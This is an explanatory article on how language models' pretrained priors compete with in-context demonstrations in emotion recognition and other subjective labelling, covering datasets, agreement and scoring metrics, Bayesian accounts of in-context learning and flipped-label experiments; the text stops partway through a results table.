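# How Pretrained Priors Bias Language Models in Emotion Recognition and Other Subjective Annotation

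## Subjective labels, prompts and priors

Emotion recognition in text is the task of deciding which emotions a piece of writing expresses. Its uses include moderating online forums and running therapeutic chatbots, and the writing is often a line or two from social media. For example, annotators for a research dataset labelled a Reddit comment that reads, in full, "Noooo not the booze" as "neutral". *Context Unlocks Emotions* (Yang, Kommineni et al., 2023) lists sadness, annoyance, anger and disappointment as other labels that could fit. It imagines three situations in which someone might write the comment: the drink spilled at a party, the writer finished it and wants more, or a friend offered a choice between booze and soda. It suggests sadness, disappointment and disapproval for the first two situations and neutral for the third.

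Researchers increasingly use large language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, for subjective labelling. These models have learned priors about which labels usually go with which texts. Because a text often does little to settle a subjective label, these priors can determine the model's answer and can outweigh the definitions or examples in the prompt.

### Annotation and disagreement

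Annotation means attaching labels to texts according to instructions. Usually several people, called annotators or raters, label each text using a codebook, a written set of label definitions and rules. Each person's answer is an annotator-level label. Dataset builders often combine these answers into one majority label, and this step has its own side effects for language models.

Annotators can disagree about the emotion in a text without either being careless, because readers bring their own background to it. In other tasks, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. If one annotator marks "Paris" as a place and another marks it as a person, at least one of them has misread the sentence. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students and community members labelled tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago for aggression. The community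 members consistently flagged more posts than the students did, out of a protective attitude towards their own neighbourhoods.

Not every label is acceptable, even when the task is subjective. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a working test, in which a label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. For the booze comment, "disappointment" passes this test and "gratitude" almost certainly fails. Raters also make plain mistakes, such as ticking both "neutral" and an emotion for the same post.

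The idea that disagreement carries information is called crowd truth, a name from *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015). Aroyo and Welty asked crowds of workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. They recorded each worker's answer as a row of ones and zeros, one for each possible relation, and added up the rows to show how the crowd read the sentence. Workers agreed on a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but split between "treats" and "prevents" on one saying that DDT was used against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics ran short. Aroyo and Welty attributed the split to the vagueness of the sentence. They still screened out bad workers, but only those who kept disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agreed with anyone else.

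Such a profile requires many annotators. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the distribution of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence, though they thought the number probably depends on the domain. Emotion datasets often have three to five. Some later researchers also use the term "crowd truth" more loosely. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, for example, include a majority vote, which keeps only the winning label and discards the spread that Aroyo and Welty wanted to preserve. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, argue that the field still treats disagreement as noise and mistakes cultural differences for random error.

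### How a language model annotates

The model writes labels in reply to a prompt. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical prompt layout. The prompt opens with an instruction to classify emotions by "selecting none, one, or multiple" from a list of permitted labels, which comes next. The demonstrations follow, which are example texts with their labels filled in. The prompt ends with the query, the text that needs a label, with the answer left blank.

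Zero-shot prompting includes no demonstrations, while few-shot prompting includes some. In both cases the model uses in-context learning, performing the task from what is in the prompt without any change to its weights, the internal numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the weights through further training on labelled examples.

These tasks are multilabel, so the instruction allows "none, one, or multiple" labels per text. With eleven emotions, each query has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible answers, compared with two when classifying a review as positive or negative.

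The demonstrations are supposed to convey the mapping, the rule that assigns labels to texts in a particular dataset, written as a function f from the set of texts X to the set of possible answers Y. The mapping is more than the dictionary meaning of the label names. Yang and colleagues point out that if a dataset offers "anger" but no "disgust", annotators may label disgust as anger, so the same word covers different texts in different datasets. "Neutral" on the booze comment may be another example. Under that dataset's codebook, raters were to choose neutral whenever they were not certain that any emotion was present, so the label can mean "unclear" as well as "calm".

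A model's prior is its prediction of the labels before it receives the user's demonstrations or definitions. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence and a posterior is the belief afterwards. Researchers cannot read the prior directly from a model they can access only through its replies, so they estimate it from the model's answers to prompts with no usable examples. They then compare those answers with its ordinary few-shot answers.

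The common name "pretrained prior" comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The name is a little misleading because later stages also shape a model's expectations. Most models that people use for annotation have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often through preference training, which uses human rankings of their outputs. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared pretrained-only models with instruction-tuned versions on demonstrations with flipped labels, where positive texts were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The tuned models were worse at following the flipped labels, even though tuning had improved their general ability to learn mappings from texts to labels.

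More recent models show a related pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families and found that current instruction tuning made models harder to steer with examples in the prompt, though it generally helped on capability tests. The study compares base models with their fully tuned versions, so it doesn't show how much preference training contributes by itself.

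### Three datasets

Three collections of social media text supply much of the evidence on priors in subjective annotation.

**SemEval 2018 Task 1 E-c** is a dataset of tweets in three languages from a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. Work on priors mostly uses the English tweets. The eleven labels are anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise and trust. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues tested on the English development set, which has 886 tweets.

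**GoEmotions** (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), the source of the booze comment, contains 58,009 English Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, labeled the comments with 27 emotions or neutral. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if no two of them agreed on a label. At least two raters agreed on some label for 94 percent of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31 percent.

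The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater answered at random but used each label as often as they usually do. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In GoEmotions, values range from 0.749 for gratitude, which people tend to express with the word "thanks", down to 0.095 for grief. Researchers often pool the 27 emotions into seven clusters (admiration, anger, fear, joy, optimism, sadness and surprise), partly to save money and partly to make the task easier.

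**The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus** swaps emotion for morality. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, gathered 16,123 comments from twelve subreddits about US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The labels come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account on which moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns:

- care: avoiding harm to others
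- equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- proportionality: reward according to merit
- loyalty: standing by one's group
- authority: deference to legitimate leaders and tradition
- purity: avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination

At least three annotators from a team of five, chosen from 27 trained undergraduates, read each comment. In training, they were told to be consistent but not to agree with colleagues against their own beliefs. The annotators leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American, so any variation in their readings is variation within a fairly narrow group.

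Kappa was mostly low here, which Trager and colleagues attribute to the rarity of moral language. After an adjustment for rarity, agreement was medium to high. In a hypothetical case, two annotators each mark 3 of 100 comments for purity but overlap on only one. They give the same answer on 96 comments (pₒ = 0.96), but chance would already produce about 94, so κ is only 0.31. The adjusted figure, 2pₒ − 1, ignores how rare the label is and comes to 0.92. It mostly reflects agreement that purity is absent, since the annotators agree on only one of the five comments that at least one of them marked.

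### Scoring a set of labels

Three scores recur in this literature, all running from 0 to 1. The Jaccard score works text by text. If Yᵢ is the set of human labels for text i and Ŷᵢ is the model's set, then over N texts

Jaccard = (1/N) Σᵢ |Yᵢ ∩ Ŷᵢ| / |Yᵢ ∪ Ŷᵢ|

that is, the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number of different labels in either, averaged over the texts. If the humans chose sadness and disappointment and the model chose disappointment and annoyance, the text scores 1/3. When both sets are empty the fraction is undefined, and the evaluator has to fix a value by convention.

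F1 works label by label. For a label l, count the texts where the model and the humans both apply it (true positives, TP), those where only the model does (false positives, FP) and those where only the humans do (false negatives, FN). Then

F1ₗ = 2TPₗ / (2TPₗ + FPₗ + FNₗ)

Macro F1 is the plain average of this over all L labels. Micro F1 adds up the counts first and computes a single fraction:

Macro F1 = (1/L) Σₗ F1ₗ

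Micro F1 = 2ΣTPₗ / (2ΣTPₗ + ΣFPₗ + ΣFNₗ)

Rare labels can make macro F1 and micro F1 differ widely. For example, a dataset might have 300 joyful texts and 10 grieving ones. A model finds 240 of the joyful texts, wrongly adds joy to 60 other texts, and never predicts grief. Its F1 is 0.80 for joy and 0 for grief, so its macro F1 is 0.40. Its micro F1 is 0.79, because the ten missed grief texts have little effect among the hundreds of decisions about joy.

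GoEmotions has a milder version of the same problem, since admiration is 30 times as common as grief. Its builders fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from before the era of prompting, as a baseline. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) gives that baseline's scores as 0.46 macro F1 and 0.51 micro F1. The figures for individual emotions, from Demszky and colleagues, vary far more:

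| Emotion | Rater agreement (κ) | BERT baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.555 | 0.78 |
| Admiration | 0.468 | 0.65 |
| Fear | 0.394 | 0.60 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 | 0.34 |
| Realization | 0.155 | 0.21 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 0.00 |

A label's rarity only partly explains a low score. The model does much better on fear, an infrequent label on which raters agree fairly well, than on annoyance, a frequent one on which they don't. A low F1 can therefore mean that the model had too few examples or that the raters never agreed on what the label covers.

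All three scores stay the same if the two sets of answers are swapped, since this only swaps false positives with false negatives. They can therefore be used to compare two runs of a model without human labels. They also give no credit for near misses. A model that answers "disappointment" for the booze comment scores zero on it, just as it would for "gratitude".

### What a short post leaves out

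Critics often say that the posts in these datasets are too short to judge. GoEmotions raters saw each comment without its author, subreddit or preceding conversation. Demszky and colleagues themselves suggest that emotions with few telltale words, such as grief and nervousness, may need more context to interpret.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out comments that did not convey their GoEmotions label well, then add a sentence or two to make the label fit. Crowd workers rated how strongly each comment conveyed the labelled emotion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the original comments ranged from 2.44 for disapproval to 3.10 for amusement, which is only moderate support for the official labels. With the added sentences, ratings rose for all nine labels tested, and the increase was statistically significant for seven.

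This is good evidence that context can determine how a comment is interpreted, but weak evidence that the original label was correct, because GPT-4 was given the label when it wrote the context. For example, one comment that called a woman crazy, "the straightjacket type", was labeled "admiration", and GPT-4 added praise for her dedication and passion.

A post's author knows its context best. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label their own posts, 729 in total, with the GoEmotions categories. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Measured against the authors' labels, annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached a macro F1 of 0.32, those who differed on at least two of the three reached 0.28, and the models reached 0.40. The models' precision, the share of their labels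 that the author had also given, was about the same as the human annotators'. They scored higher because they found more of the emotions that the authors reported. More than half of the posts included images, so short text can't fully explain the low scores.

How damaging this is depends on what the labels are for. The author's private state doesn't matter in a study of how a post comes across to strangers, but this is a real problem for anyone building a therapeutic chatbot, which needs to recognize what the user feels.

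Missing context also makes priors harder to study. When a post supports several readings, a human rater relies on experience to choose one, and a model presumably relies on its prior. If the model's answer differs from the dataset's label, the prior may have overridden a mapping that the demonstrations made clear, or neither the post nor the demonstrations may have indicated the label.

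## How examples compete with the expectations a model already has

When the demonstrations in a prompt disagree with a model's prior, the model's answer can follow only one of the two. Researchers have mostly studied this conflict on tasks simpler than emotion recognition, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. On such tasks, they can scramble or reverse the labels in the prompt and still know the right answer under either mapping.

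### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Much of the later work builds on or disputes the account Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then nationality, then occupation. Xie and colleagues call this shared hidden structure a concept. Their example prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". Real biographies don't jump between people like this, but the model can still infer a concept it learned in training from the pattern, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

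On this account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As the prompt includes more demonstrations, the weight p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that produced them, and the other concepts' contributions to the average shrink toward zero. The prompt shifts weight among tasks the model has already learned rather than teaching it a new one.

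Xie and colleagues proved that this works in an artificial setting, where each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each step. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training data contained the prompt's concept, and that each demonstration does more to distinguish that concept from others than the prompt's unnatural format does to obscure the difference. A dataset's labelling scheme could fail either condition. Its mapping from texts to labels may be one that no training document followed, or it may differ from a familiar mapping on so few texts that most demonstrations fit both.

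### A worked example

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in its odds form, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) apply to prompting in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. For a new mapping and a familiar one, with demonstrations of texts xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it reads

P(new | demonstrations) / P(familiar | demonstrations) = [P(new) / P(familiar)] × Πᵢ [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, new) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, familiar)]

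The first bracket is the prior odds. Each demonstration then multiplies these odds by a ratio that measures how much better the new mapping predicts its label. If both mappings give a text the same label, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for the familiar mapping, the task has two labels, and the prompt holds 25 demonstrations. The mappings agree on 20 of the texts and differ on 5, and all 5 carry the label that the new mapping predicts. The result now depends on how often labels are wrong, meaning how often they depart from whichever mapping is in force:

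| Share of labels that are wrong | Factor per differing text | Factor from all five | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.3 | about 69 | familiar mapping leads by about 14 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | about 2.5 million | new mapping leads by about 2,500 to 1 |

The same five examples fail to overturn the prior when 30 percent of labels are wrong, but easily overturn it when 5 percent are. At 30 percent, it would take nine differing texts, or about 45 demonstrations at the same rate of disagreement. At 5 percent, three differing texts would be enough.

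How much a demonstration should change a model's predictions depends on the label error rate the model assumes, not the actual rate, and assuming a high rate is reasonable for labels as disputed as those in GoEmotions. A model that assumes noisy labels should treat a surprising label as a probable mistake, so ignoring a handful of demonstrations can be correct.

These numbers are only an illustration. The prior odds are invented, and a real model would be weighing far more than two mappings.

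### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Models also don't update exactly as the formula requires. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a consequence of Bayesian updating called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin. It can forecast flip 51 directly, or it can first invent flips 51 to 59 and then forecast flip 60. The forecast for flip 60, averaged over many invented sequences, should match the forecast for flip 51, because invented flips add no information about the coin.

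Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some experiments, GPT-4. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model; GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range even on the shorter sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about patients with and without a symptom.

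The long-sequence failures are the weaker evidence, since a small chance of error at each step accumulates. All of the datasets were also small and synthetic, and a model that labels tweets doesn't first generate its own examples, as the models in these tests did. Still, the results rule out the strict claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. More recently, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found, across several kinds of test, that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

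Some departures from Bayesian updating are systematic. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models streams of dice rolls and other random draws whose probabilities shifted over time. The models updated in a roughly Bayesian way but gave progressively less weight to older evidence. Bigelow and colleagues likewise fit their models' behaviour with a rule in which total evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

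Discounting earlier demonstrations could matter a great deal for a new mapping. If each demonstration counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, and the prior doesn't fade, all the demonstrations together can never count for more than ten undiscounted ones, however long the prompt is. In the worked example, only one demonstration in five separates the mappings, so the prompt supplies the equivalent of about two that do. Two such demonstrations multiply the odds by about 5 if 30 percent of labels are wrong and by about 360 if 5 percent are, both short of 1,000.

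Models can also err in the opposite direction, by giving too much weight to an odd example. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested models on tasks where the prior doesn't help, such as inferring which arithmetic operation a set of examples follows. Without demonstrations, the models scored at chance. Corrupting one demonstration in prompts of up to eight lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and the damage depended on the corrupted example's position in the prompt. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81 percent of the wrong answers followed the corrupted example. By the arithmetic above, seven examples against one should favour the majority's rule by about 160 to 1, even if 30 percent of labels are wrong and both rules start out equally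 likely.

The odds formula is a good guide to which factors should matter: the strength of the prior, the number of examples that separate the mappings, and the expected noise. However, it does not predict well what a particular model will do.

### Do the labels in the prompt matter?

The experimental dispute began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which found that replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The study tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), each with two methods of reading off an answer, on 26 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, question answering and other tasks. A standard prompt had 16 demonstrations.

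Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points for several of the models. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and what format to use, while the model itself supplies the mapping from text to label.

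This fits the account of Xie and colleagues, because film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" identify the task as sentiment analysis no matter which label goes with which review. It also explains why random-label prompts are useful, since they keep everything about a task except the mapping from inputs to labels. The model's answers to such a prompt are an estimate of its prior, and the work on emotion recognition uses them that way.

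A rebuttal followed within months. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argued that averaging across datasets had hidden large effects. For each of 17 classification datasets, its experiments varied the share of correct labels in the prompt, s, and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy, y:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ measures how much accuracy depends on whether the labels in the prompt are correct. It averaged about 0.31, so accuracy was on average about 31 points lower when all the labels were wrong than when all were right. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

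The disagreement comes partly from method. Min and colleagues got some of their main results with the "channel" method, in which the model scores how well each label predicts the text instead of how well the text predicts each label. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that this method makes results less sensitive to wrong labels. Task difficulty also matters, because the model struggled on the datasets with slopes below 0.1 even when the labels were correct, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much. Min and colleagues had already noted that some of their models were barely better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

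Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found another reason the effect had been easy to miss. Accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer is right, so it doesn't change if random labels lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.60. Kossen and colleagues therefore also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. They tested models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that would fit.

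When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. For the largest Llama 2 model on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, log likelihood fell by 0.51, which means the probability of the correct label fell by about 40 percent (as a geometric average). The effect grew with prompt length and tended to be greater for larger models, so an experiment with 16 demonstrations and mostly small models would tend to understate it.

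They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They gave models private messages between two of the researchers and asked which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models beat chance. This is evidence against the view that models learn nothing from the pairing of texts and labels.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both sides were partly right because two abilities are at work. Task recognition uses the demonstrations to identify a known task and then applies the prior. Task learning picks up a new mapping from the pairs. If a model only recognises tasks, it makes no difference which label goes with which text:

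p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left the model sees matched pairs. On the right it sees the same texts and the same labels with the matching removed.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities with three kinds of prompt. "Gold" prompts had correct labels, so the model could use both abilities. "Random" prompts had random labels, which left only recognition. "Abstract" prompts replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed the task instructions, so the model had to learn the mapping from the pairs. Even the digit 0 was biased towards "negative", so they reshuffled the assignment for every prompt.

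Across 16 datasets, including sentiment and toxicity, accuracy on random-label prompts stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, already beat chance by about 10 points with eight random-label examples. Accuracy on abstract prompts rose with both model size and number of examples. For the largest models, it exceeded accuracy on random-label prompts when there were more than 16 examples. It rose more steeply for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests that models rely more on the prior when a task is hard.

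The separation is imperfect. A model that sorts reviews into 0 and 1 may be recognising sentiment and learning only what the symbols stand for. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour might count as an advanced form of task recognition. Abstract labels also don't conflict with the prior, so success with them doesn't show that a model can drop a mapping it already has.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining. They found that the abilities compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

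### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels in the demonstrations directly tests whether they can override a model's prior, because every example then contradicts it. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* did this with 16 demonstrations per class and averaged the results over six tasks. It scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy stays at its usual level if a model ignores the flipped labels and falls below 50 percent if it follows them.

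The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with normal labels to 22.5 percent when every label in the examples was flipped. Small models' accuracy hardly changed. The original GPT-3 models never fell below chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, which was only pretrained, fell as low as 31 percent, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance at any size.

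The study concluded that large models can override their priors and small ones can't. The evidence that size is responsible is clearest for PaLM, because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. It is weaker for text-davinci-002, because OpenAI hadn't published the model's size and its training differed from that of the original GPT-3. Text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't necessarily stop a model from following examples with flipped labels.

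Kossen and colleagues disagreed with both parts of this conclusion. In their experiments, smaller models responded to flipped labels, and larger ones never fully adopted them. Accuracy on flipped labels rose above chance, but confidence levelled off much lower than with normal labels, and the gap remained when the prompt was full. Instructions explaining the flip helped at first but stopped helping as demonstrations were added. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels and harder than normal ones, as one would expect if the difficulty comes from the prior rather than the unfamiliar format.

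Kossen and colleagues also switched the mapping partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, models favoured whichever kind had come last. Zhang and colleagues later measured the same discounting of older evidence. A cap on the total weight of the evidence is one possible cause of the plateau.

The two studies appear to contradict each other largely because they use different criteria for overriding a prior. A model can give the flipped answer most of the time, which is what accuracy measures, but with far less confidence than it gives the normal answer. Accuracy may be enough for someone who only collects labels. The lower confidence matters more when the text is ambiguous, because the model then reverts to the normal answer more easily.

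### Small models with eight examples

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, applied the flipped-label test to the smaller open models that many people run themselves. The study covered eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks, using prompts with one to eight demonstrations. Its main finding was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition, and the paper concludes that prompting can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size.

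That number carries no information, because the definition forces it to be zero. The rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label:

override rate = P(answer = y\* and answer = φ(y\*))

Here y\* is the true label and φ is the flip. Since φ always changes the label, no answer can equal both y\* and φ(y\*). A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them.

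With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the flipped labels 52.6 percent of the time on SST-2 and 51.6 percent on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. Both figures are close to chance, so the model hadn't learned the reversed mapping. Without demonstrations, its answers were right about 90 percent of the time on SST-2 and so agreed with the flipped labels only about 10 percent of the time, which means the model hadn't kept its old mapping either.

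Accuracy against the true labels on SST-2 shows how the models got there:

| Flipped demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 78.5% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 68.6% | 84.8% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 37.4% | 47.4% | 81.6% | 63.0% |

The base version of Llama ended with accuracy well below 50 percent, following the flipped labels about 63 percent of the time. On ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, its accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, against 53.7 percent for the instruction-tuned version, so a tuned model again followed flipped labels less than its base model did. Most of the curves were still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, where the experiment stopped. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy had barely moved. *Larger language models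 do in-context learning differently* used 32 demonstrations for a two-label task. Krishna Kumar's data therefore show that eight examples are usually too few for these models, but not what effect thirty would have.

In two-label tasks such as sentiment, any answer that abandons the old mapping matches the new one, so confusion looks the same as learning. Tasks with more labels can separate the two. Krishna Kumar rotated four news-topic labels, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic 43.9 percent of the time and the rotated topic 20.8 percent. The remaining third or so of its answers matched neither. The examples had weakened the old mapping without replacing it with the new one, which is a worrying sign for emotion schemes with eleven or more labels.

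### Overriding a prior in images

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports more favourable results for models that read images as well as text. The models were shown pictures that break a familiar pattern, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, models often answer two. The examples in the prompt were other pictures with correct answers, such as a five-legged dog, balanced where possible so that no answer was more common than another. The main test had 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones, covering leg counts, colours, shapes, directions and spatial relations.

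With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on the altered images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 points on the altered images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. These uneven gains suggest that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally with both kinds of image. The 4- and 8-billion versions gained less, and the 8-billion version got worse at judging the direction of objects in unusual poses. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. Four other model families at around 30 billion parameters also improved overall, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

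Wang and colleagues also weakened the prior directly, by locating the parts of the model's internal image representation that stood for "peacock" and blocking the model from using them when it answered. Without any demonstrations, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on leg counting by 14.2 points, and accuracy on all five tasks was higher than when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen parts. The model could evidently count the legs already, but its knowledge of peacocks had interfered.

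These gains are consistent with the flipped-label results because the two experiments require different things of the model. After a demonstration with a five-legged dog, the model has to report what is in the picture, which it already knows how to do. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the examples shift belief from one known task to another. When labels are flipped or rotated, the model has to use a word against its meaning. Emotion datasets fall between these cases, since "anger" keeps its rough meaning but its boundaries shift between datasets.

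Demonstrations also did not reliably improve a skill that was already weak. When the researchers asked for counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others. In images, this kind of control can separate a strong prior from a missing skill because anyone can check the count, but there is no such check for the emotion in a short post.

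## Measuring the pull of the prior in emotion recognition

Researchers can compare a model's answers with one another even when nobody can verify the right answer. Chochlakis and colleagues did this in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* to measure the prior's influence in emotion recognition. They checked whether each model's few-shot answers were closer to the human labels or to the model's estimated prior. They expected the prior to limit scores on such tasks, and more so in larger models.

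### Three estimates of the prior

The study estimated each model's prior with three kinds of prompt:

- **No demonstrations.** The model gets the instruction, the list of emotions and the query.
- **Labels from the dataset's own distribution.** The demonstrations are real texts, but each carries a set of labels drawn at random from the dataset. In symbols, the prompt samples from p(x)p(y) instead of p(x, y).
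- **Labels by coin flip.** Each emotion has a 50 percent chance of appearing on each text, independently of the others.

Drawing whole label sets from the dataset preserves how often each emotion occurs and which emotions occur together. Assigning each label by coin flip loses both patterns and, with SemEval's eleven emotions, gives tweets an average of 5.5 labels, far more than annotators normally do.

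The choice of estimate for the prior affected the results. Answers from the zero-shot and coin-flip prompts were less similar to both the human labels and the models' other answers. Some smaller models could not follow the instruction without demonstrations. Chochlakis and colleagues therefore based their main results on labels from the dataset's distribution, which they considered the more realistic prior. This choice also favours their hypothesis, because the estimate that most resembles a model's other answers tends to give the largest pull.

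### The pull measure

The pull compares two similarities:

pull = similarity(few-shot answers, prior answers) − similarity(few-shot answers, human labels)

Suppose the human labels for a tweet are {joy, optimism}, the model's few-shot answer is {joy, love}, and its prior answer is {joy, love, trust}. The few-shot answer and the human labels share one of three distinct labels, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. The few-shot answer and the prior answer share two of three, so their similarity is 2/3. The pull is the difference, 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3.

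Demonstrations can have an effect even when the pull is positive. In this example, the prior answer has a similarity of only 1/4 to the human labels, so the demonstrations moved the model slightly closer to those labels. The study therefore also reported how much few-shot prompting improved on the prior's score.

### Design

The researchers tested the models on SemEval's 886 development tweets and on 800 GoEmotions comments with the seven pooled labels. In the main experiments, they used 5, 15 or 25 randomly chosen demonstrations and ran each set-up three times. The models were Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 included in some baseline comparisons. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so differences between runs came mainly from changes to the prompt.

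The benchmark was Demux, a BERT-based classifier fine-tuned on labelled emotion data. For this comparison, the language models had the help of the 25 demonstrations most similar to each query.

### Results

Demux still beat every language model, and on GoEmotions its score was more than 50 percent higher. Few-shot prompting rarely improved much on the best score from a random-label prompt. GPT-3.5 scored about the same as its prior in every setup.

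Most models had a positive pull even though their prompts contained the correct labels. Only smaller models ever had a negative pull. Adding demonstrations did not generally make the answers less similar to the prior. On SemEval, GPT-3.5's answers remained closer to its prior than to the human labels, even with 85 demonstrations chosen for similarity to the query.

The appendix has detailed figures for Llama 2 70B on GoEmotions. These are micro F1 scores, with the pull worked out from them:

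| Demonstrations | Prior vs human labels | Few-shot vs human labels | Few-shot vs prior | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
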